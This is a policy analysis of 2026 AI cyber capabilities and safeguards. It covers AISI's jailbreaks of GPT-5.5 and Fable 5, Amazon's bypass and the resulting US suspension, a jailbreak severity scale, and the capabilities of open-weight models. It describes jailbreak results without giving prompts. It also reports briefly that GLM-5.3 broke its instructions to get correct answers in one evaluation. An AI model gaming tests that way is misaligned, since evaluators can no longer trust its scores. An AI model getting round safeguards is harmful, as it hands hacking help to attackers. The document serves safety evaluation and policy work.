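No model publicly matched Mythos Preview on these tests for 16 days. Anthropic's head start was longer, because its staff had been using the model for 58 days when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 may also have been further behind than the table suggests, if AISI tested the weaker preliminary version of Mythos Preview that Epoch AI found in several early comparisons. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a newer Mythos later completed all of AISI's simulations.

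The Decoder suggested that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution, or that it had restricted Mythos for lack of computing power. The test results weaken the case for withholding a model, but they cannot show that OpenAI's release was safe, because that depended on whether the safeguards worked.

### A jailbreak in six hours

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including tasks that the model carries out on its own over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times. AISI tried to check the final configuration, but the version it received was misconfigured, so it could not tell whether the updates worked.

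This matters more for OpenAI's approach than it would have for Anthropic's. Glasswing's partners had a head start, and attackers had no public version of Mythos Preview to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on real uses of the model. But most defenders got GPT-5.5 on the same day as everyone else, so their lead over attackers lasted only as long as the safeguards did. If the repairs failed, a team as skilled as AISI's could have had unrestricted use of the model within a day of release.

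In return, far more defenders could start work immediately. OpenAI said in April that its code-scanning product, Codex Security, had already helped fix more than 3,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. This isn't comparable with Anthropic's figure of 10,000 for Glasswing, which counts flaws found, not fixed. But OpenAI's total shows that defenders could do a great deal with models on general sale.

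### What hours-to-jailbreak measures

Six hours is a strong result by the standards of earlier tests. Xander Davies, who works on AISI's jailbreak research, uses expert time as a rough measure of how well safeguards hold up. Besides the roughly 40-fold gap between two systems released six months apart, Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compares providers and subjects:

| What differed | Shortest time | Longest time |
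|---|---|---|
| Release date, six months apart (biological misuse) | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Company that made the model | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| Subject, within one model | 10 minutes | 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The 10 minutes in the last comparison were for other kinds of harmful request. GPT-5.5's six hours suggest that OpenAI had since raised its defences against hacking to about the level the best systems had reached for biology. However, different tests are only roughly comparable, and AISI's methods also improve.

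Davies attributes the progress to the money and work that companies put into safeguards. More capable models are not necessarily harder to jailbreak. When AISI compared models' scores on a science benchmark with their resistance to attack, differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance. A company can therefore release a much more capable model that is no better protected than its last one. Davies also expects attacks to grow more sophisticated as defences do.

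The measure is how long an expert takes to find an attack that gets answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A novice would probably need far longer, but may need only minutes once somebody publishes the attack. The 10-minute result for the weaker system came from an attack that was already public when the tester began.

Automation can also reduce the human time needed to find jailbreaks. In February 2026, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Developers automate the search too. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent over 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time looking for universal jailbreaks.

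A test that records only working hours also leaves out account bans. An attacker who spends six hours probing a model sends many suspicious requests, and OpenAI may close the account before the attacker finishes. Opening another account costs money and may require another identity, so the test can make an attack look easier than it would be for a real criminal.

The measure also doesn't show how long a jailbreak keeps working, which matters as much for lead time as the hours spent finding it. OpenAI reproduces reported jailbreaks, changes the safeguards and tests them again. An attack that took six hours to find might work for an afternoon if its discoverer posts it online, or for months if a criminal group keeps it secret.

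OpenAI argues more broadly that serious harm requires a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the whole chain, so an attacker who gets one forbidden answer may still fail later. This is persuasive when the barriers fail independently, but less so for a universal jailbreak, because the same technique may get past one barrier after another. The universal jailbreak AISI found worked on multi-step tasks.

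### Astra and the "Critical" rating

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for severe risks from its models. Under it, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can do either of two things without human help:

- find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal

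On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model still in development. It delayed the release, then confirmed the rating in early September. OpenAI had released its first model at the level below, "High", only in February.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious browser flaws disclosed more recently. On this test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it built complete exploits against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

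These findings weakened one of OpenAI's arguments for broad access. The company had said that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, which favours defenders, but Astra could do both. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of the hardest class of challenges in a test on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate on the class just below had risen from 17% to 39%.

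OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At launch it would help the public with defensive tasks such as reviewing code but would not write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI applied a stricter version of these limits to accounts it considered risky.

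In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and the tests covered only the model's own refusals, not the additional classifiers and account checks. Still, a high refusal rate alone cannot establish that safeguards will hold against a persistent attacker.

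### AISI's hardest range

AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 1 December. The institute had spent five months building a new range called Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design. Earlier ranges contained a weak path for models to find, but according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the Zero Energy network had no deliberate way in.

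| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | \$429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | \$168 |

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about \$50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen before in its ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

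A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and nobody was defending the network. Even so, this is a large change from April, when no model could reliably take over even "The Last Ones". AISI judged that the new results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models.

The institute switched off the safeguards for these tests, so the results indicate what a jailbreak could unlock rather than what a member of the public can do with either model. A typical run cost \$168, which would hardly deter an attacker who got past the safeguards.

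### Who may use Astra, and on what terms

In August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue for most defensive work and Daybreak Red for authorised attacks and exploit development. It introduced the more permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had been complaining of frequent refusals across frontier models. At the end of November, these were the terms:

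| Model | General public | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, except within organisations approved for Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Access |
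| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Separate approval |

GPT-6 Cyber, the most restricted of these, dates from 5 November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as a specialised model for finding and confirming exploitable flaws, trained to stay within limits the researcher sets.

Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red. An independent researcher who passes the identity check therefore gets fewer refusals on older models but no change on either version of Astra. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it would extend advanced security work to Blue members after a first group of testers. Nearly three months later, it had done so only for those whose organisations also had Red approval.

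OpenAI had thus moved towards the selective access it had argued against in April, while Anthropic had widened access and since October had let individuals apply to use Mythos 5.1 for defensive work. OpenAI still lets anyone use GPT-6.2 Astra under standard safeguards, which is useful for ordinary code review. But an attacker with a working jailbreak could get more hacking help from it than a verified independent researcher who follows the rules could.

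## Claude Fable 5: public release behind classifiers, and its suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Fable 5 runs behind a new set of classifiers, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic charged \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens for either version, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

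### What happens when a classifier fires

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions describes two classifiers that check Fable 5's traffic. A probe screens every conversation. If it flags something, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the system blocks it or lets it through based on both results. Anthropic trained this second classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on simulated attacks, with an emphasis on long autonomous tasks.

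When a request is blocked in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model at the time, answers instead, and the user sees a notice about the switch. Developers using the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have opted into the same fallback. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, suspected distillation, and work on building frontier AI models.

For hacking, the fallback makes Fable 5 about as capable as Opus 4.8. Anthropic's tests of the underlying models indicate how much ability this holds back:

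| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| Progress towards full exploits in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 78% | 40% |
| Working exploits in Firefox's JavaScript engine | 88.4% | 8.8% |

Opus 4.8 is nearly as good at reproducing flaws but much worse at exploiting them. Epoch AI had found the clearest evidence of Mythos Preview's lead in exploitation. On ExploitBench, the classifiers flagged 407 of Fable 5's 410 attempts, after an average of 27 of a possible 300 turns.

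Anthropic also began storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The records help Anthropic detect attacks spread over many requests, but the policy deterred some outside testers. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations because Anthropic would have kept a copy of the foundation's private questions.

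### Four categories and a safety margin

Under Glasswing, Anthropic had sorted suspicious cyber use into three categories and blocked none of them. For Fable 5, Anthropic describes four categories, including ordinary defensive work:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
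| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, block a large share |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing malware | Allow |

A search for vulnerabilities can fall into either dual-use category, depending on whether other widely available models could find the same flaw. This test is a sensible measure of what an attacker would gain, but it is hard to apply to a request. A user who asks the model to check code usually doesn't know what flaws it has, and the request looks the same whether the flaw is obvious or one that only a top expert would spot.

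Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic's classifiers block any request that doesn't look clearly safe, including requests the company believes are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra blocking the safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the margin was much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers may reach only requests that Anthropic blocked as a precaution, and the company calls this a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak is more serious because it unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour.

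### How the safeguards stood up to testing

At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. According to the system card, Anthropic estimated the hours from about 100,000 attempts, and participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind similar safeguards, not Fable 5. They found two jailbreaks, both limited to particular, simpler tasks. A private contest on Fable 5 received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants in both contests lacked API access, which ruled out the heavily automated attacks that a well-equipped criminal group might use.

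Professional testers got further. Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that made Fable 5 answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete one. AISI was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, got Opus 4.8 behind Fable-style safeguards to exploit a Firefox flaw, using a method that took five days to adapt to the final safeguards. These results are consistent with Anthropic's expectation that the safeguards would withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts.

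AISI's experts had needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, but the institute warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to longer tasks. Anthropic made a more direct comparison by running the same automated attacker against several of its own models. The attacker got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of a set of short hacking tasks, Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, and Fable 5 to complete 5%. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak of its live system on more realistic ones.

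### What the safeguards cost users

In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. That is an average over all users, most of whom were presumably doing nothing related to security or biology. Tests of technical work triggered the classifiers far more often. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collected figures from outside testers, and the Terminal-Bench figure is Anthropic's own:

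| Test | Share refused or rerouted |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index of ten tests | About 8% of tasks |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (programming from the command line) | 20.9% of attempts |
| Agents' Last Exam (long tasks) | About 35% of tasks |
| Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

On Terminal-Bench, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, so the safeguards removed about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not report a separate Fable 5 score on ProgramBench, where a model must rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work altogether.

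Security researchers complained immediately. SC Media quotes Valentina Palmiotti, head of offensive research at IBM's X-Force, who wrote that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security researcher, reported that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards, although Anthropic intended to allow secure coding.

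### The suspension

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the US government intervened. Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards and used it to make the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites press reports that a US company raised the matter with senior officials. The reported concern was that a bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities, including finding zero-days and writing working exploits.

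Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had signed it. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The order took effect at once, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. In a blog post with the same title as Anthropic's statement, the software developer Willison (2026) recorded losing access at 9:59 pm.

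The Commerce Department based the order on its powers over emerging technologies and on a rule meant to keep sensitive items from foreign military intelligence services. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had previously advised that using cloud software remotely did not count as an export, and the industry had relied on that advice. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

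Outsiders could not examine the government's reasoning. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an official had confirmed the department sent the letter. The government had not released the text when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* appeared, and Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

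The suspension also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were supposed to have a head start. Anthropic left its other models running, so Glasswing partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview, which was almost as good at hacking. On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 stayed offline.

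Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to new models and their safeguards, and to warn it promptly of significant jailbreaks. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the cutoff.

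*Fable's Return and Fallout*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes the order as the first government intervention to suspend general access to an AI model. The order also affected other developers. OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, while officials worked out the review process that a White House order of 2 June had called for.

Anthropic warned that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Mercor, a company that tests AI models on professional work, measured the effect in *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*. Fable 5's score on Mercor's software engineering benchmark had fallen by about 10 points since June, to 54.8%. Nearly all of the loss came from diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. Results on other professional work barely changed. The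 classifier thus made Fable 5 considerably less useful for debugging in order to close a bypass that, by Anthropic's own account, gave attackers nothing new.

### How serious was the bypass?

Anthropic called the directive a misunderstanding. In its statement of 12 June, it said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It argued that if governments recalled a model every time someone found a narrow jailbreak, no frontier developer could release anything new.

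Anthropic's later tests supported the point about other models, as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one exploit demonstration, which the statement of 12 June had not mentioned. Most of what outsiders know about the bypass comes from Anthropic, which had a strong interest in showing that it was harmless.

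The defence is also hard to reconcile with how Anthropic had presented the model. In its launch announcement, the company said Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model, and on 30 June it still called the model "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". A government that hears this has reason to worry when someone gets past the safeguards within three days. Confusingly, Anthropic's own compliance framework puts Mythos 5 in the lower of two tiers of cyber risk.

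Anthropic answers that the underlying model is dangerous but the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, which the safeguards had blocked as part of the safety margin. These claims are consistent, but the first results of a bypass are weak evidence of how far it can go. AISI's testers first got answers to single questions, and about two days later they had extended their jailbreak to parts of longer attacks. Officials could reasonably have asked whether someone could extend Amazon's technique in the same way.

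But AISI's findings also undermine the case for the directive. Anthropic had published them on launch day, and they look at least as serious as what Amazon found. If a partial jailbreak was reason enough to withdraw Fable 5, the government should have objected to its release. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, CAISI, examined the original and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The published evidence justified a short investigation, but not cutting off every foreign user without warning.

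### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Part of the trouble was that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, which is informational, through low, medium and high to CJS-4, which is critical. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four measures:

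- capability gain: how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or types of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could learn the technique

A jailbreak that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth. One that is already public gets the full score for discoverability, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept secret, can score zero. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They may raise that level, for example when no quick fix exists or when the jailbreak is more dangerous combined with another, but they may not lower it.

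Capability gain matters most, because a score of zero ends the assessment at CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the jailbreak is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw, made public in December 2021, in a logging tool built into a great deal of Java software. In the example, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical AI model and gets it to find Log4Shell when no other tool can. That jailbreak receives a higher rating because it gives the attacker something valuable. Getting a model to find the same flaw today has zero capability gain and rates CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner already detects it.

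Under this rule, Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0, since so many other models produced the same results. The scale therefore turns the argument Anthropic used to defend itself in June into a general principle. It is some reassurance that Amazon, whose researchers had reported the bypass, helped draft the scale.

The example also implies that safeguards become less valuable as capability spreads. Once an open-weight model can write exploits as well as Mythos 5, a jailbreak that unlocks this skill in Fable 5 gives attackers nothing new, and the classifiers mainly obstruct defenders. Anthropic should then relax the classifiers. The draft already applies similar reasoning when it treats vulnerability searches as low risk if other tools can do them.

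The CJS scale measures what one jailbreak adds to the abilities attackers already have, so the rating drops when those abilities grow. Officials who judged the danger by CJS levels alone might think it was falling just as attackers were gaining unrestricted use of stronger models.

Another difficulty is deciding which tools attackers already have. Amazon's bypass was an easy case because other models did the same work without a jailbreak. But two rival closed models might both be able to write advanced exploits and both have known jailbreaks. If assessors counted each jailbroken model as an existing tool when they scored the other, both jailbreaks would rate CJS-0 and neither developer would have an urgent reason to fix its own. The draft refers to "publicly deployed resources" without making clear whether jailbroken models count. Counting only tools that attackers can use without defeating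 a safeguard would solve the problem.

### Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

Anthropic set different limits for Claude Opus 5, released on 24 July. Anyone can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Its classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled programs, which attackers do more often than defenders. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* predicted that these classifiers would intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The company did not require customers to let it keep their data.

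Opus 5 needed less protection because it was worse at exploiting flaws. Anthropic had avoided training it on cyber tasks, as with Opus 4.8. It still came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained far behind at turning them into exploits. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 attributes its skill at finding them to general improvements in capability. These results suggest that developers can hold back exploit writing more easily than discovery. Unlike a classifier, a gap in the model's skills also remains after someone steals or publishes the weights, at least until further training fills it.

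But the omitted training may not explain the difference, because Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack either, and that model was still exceptionally good at writing exploits. General improvements may have produced the skill in the stronger model but not yet in Opus 5. The gap between the Opus and Mythos classes also closed quickly. By autumn, Opus 5.5 had overtaken Mythos 5.1 on the benchmark of complete attacks.

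Anthropic adjusted Fable's classifiers more gradually. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change on 7 August that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. For the more capable Fable 5.1, the company chose a wider safety margin against hacking. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers still produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but fire more often than those on Opus 5. Anthropic counts only unintended blocks as false positives, so this comparison may leave out harmless requests that the wider margin blocks on purpose. The company had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak of Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

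## GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro: how far open-weight models trail

Anthropic's classifiers keep Fable 5's hacking ability from attackers only until attackers can download an equally capable model. On 4 November 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI has since found it about as good at attacking simulated networks as Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 without the cyber safeguards. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so open-weight models trailed by 148 days.

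### Computing a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well as the open-weight model to the day the open-weight model's weights became public. The lag from 9 June to 4 November is 148 days.

The lag depends on the ability measured. On an index of general ability, Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had been out for 64 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro therefore trailed by more than twice as much in hacking as in general ability, perhaps partly because Moonshot had removed hacking material from the model's training data.

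The lag is shortest when a new open-weight model is released, and then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a stronger open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro's general lag was 64 days at release and had grown to 93 by 3 December, when nothing better had yet appeared. Defenders therefore usually have a somewhat longer lead than the figure at release suggests.

### AISI's July study

AISI published its first estimate for hacking in July 2026. It tested DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, on its 70 narrow tasks. It also ran each model ten times on "The Last Ones", with up to 100 million tokens per run.

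At all four difficulty levels of the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both open-weight models did worse on the network. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best hacking models even when it was new.

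AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore combines two separate measurements and is not a margin of error. GLM-5.2 lags by four months on short tasks and by seven on a long attack. AISI treats the seven-month figure as weaker evidence because it has far fewer ranges than tasks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan.

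AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Those tests were internal, so outsiders cannot check how much of the narrowing came from one unusually good release.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run, at the prices their developers advertised:

| Work | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Range run of 100 million tokens | About \$85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | \$46 (GLM-5.2), \$1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
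| Narrow task that both models always solved | \$15.17 (Opus 4.6) | \$6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| Narrow task that both models always solved | \$12.50 (Opus 4.5) | \$0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

At advertised prices, one full run with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though AISI's actual costs may have differed because it ran the open-weight models through other providers. The extra runs would help an attacker if the cheaper model failed through bad luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

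DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally declined a narrow task, mostly in reverse engineering, but AISI still completed its tests. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated both models because it did not tune its set-up to them. It also warned that it could not predict from the result whether open-weight developers would match the much larger jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

The US government's testing centre reached a similar estimate with different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several benchmarks on one scale, on which 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GLM-5.2 came out level with Opus 4.6, as it had on AISI's narrow tasks. But the scores also show how far the best closed models had moved on by then:

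| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (progress towards exploits) | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |

CAISI also sent GLM-5.2 openly malicious requests, and the model refused most of them. It refused none of ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no malicious purpose. An attacker can leave the purpose out, so such refusals offer little protection even before anyone modifies the weights.

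### Kimi K3 on ExploitBench

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, tested it together within a week. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concentrates on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and earns points for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, the only stage that gives an attacker full control.

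The table combines the institutes' figures with the exact scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited completely | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Steps completed on "The Last Ones" | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 earned almost a third of the points without completing a single exploit. The second row matters more to an attacker who wants a working exploit, and by that measure Kimi K3 was no improvement on GLM-5.2. The scores in the first row are also inexact. GLM-5.2 had scored 21.4% in CAISI's own report two weeks earlier, so a difference of three points may not be meaningful.

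On the simulated network, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, just above Opus 4.6's 16. Opus 4.6 dates from February, which implies a lag of about five months. Kimi K3 also took over the whole network in one of its ten runs. The first model to do that was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, so by this measure the lag was between three and four months. But one success in ten runs is weak evidence, and four closed models on general release had already completed the network, the best of them in six or seven runs out of ten.

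Later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out, so a model that reaches step 17 of 32 has done less than half the work. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, recovering from failed approaches and keeping track of what it had already done, but it solved nothing in the company's hardest set.

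The institutes called their assessment preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests they could run, and Kimi K3's place on CAISI's overall scale depends on ExploitBench alone. In the tests, the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

Kimi K3's weakness at exploits is odd, because the model did well on general benchmarks. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it on Claude's answers, as a US official alleged, and that Anthropic's classifiers would then have kept most advanced hacking out of the training material.

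### Did GLM-5.3 reach Mythos Preview's level?

Two months later, by mid-September, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that could write complete exploits and whose safeguards were easy to bypass. CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared it to Mythos Preview because both could build exploits from start to finish without human help, and wrote that models with similar capabilities to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Abdullahi (2026) used the more cautious "nears" in the title *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*.

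Epoch AI's independent estimate is a useful check because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and had predicted in June that other companies would release models of this class without safeguards. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models from 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.

Z.ai must have released GLM-5.3 by 17 September, when CAISI published its assessment of the model. Six to seven months before that date is 17 February to 17 March, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so by this count GLM-5.3 matched the generation before Mythos Preview. If it had equalled Mythos Preview, its lag would have been at most 163 days, or 5.4 months.

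However, Epoch AI's staff have also counted back from October. In the 23 October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) compared "today's best open-weight model" with the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. That moves the window to between 23 March and 23 April, which includes Mythos Preview.

The same estimate can thus support or contradict the claim, depending on a difference of about five weeks in the starting date. Those five weeks matter more than usual because Epoch AI had put Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend, so a model just short of that jump would be far weaker than one just past it.

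The evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits but probably did not equal it across all kinds of hacking. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular saw the model succeed at multi-stage attacks but also break its instructions in a separate evaluation. Some of its test results therefore need to be read with care, because a model that gets an answer by breaking the rules of a test may not have the skill the test is meant to measure.

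For defenders, GLM-5.3's exact rank matters less than the change since July, when neither GLM-5.2 nor Kimi K3 had completed one exploit on ExploitBench.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Mythos 5

By late 2026 the best closed models could complete "The Last Ones" most of the time, so AISI built harder networks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares the two models on three of these networks and concludes that the gap has "broadly held".

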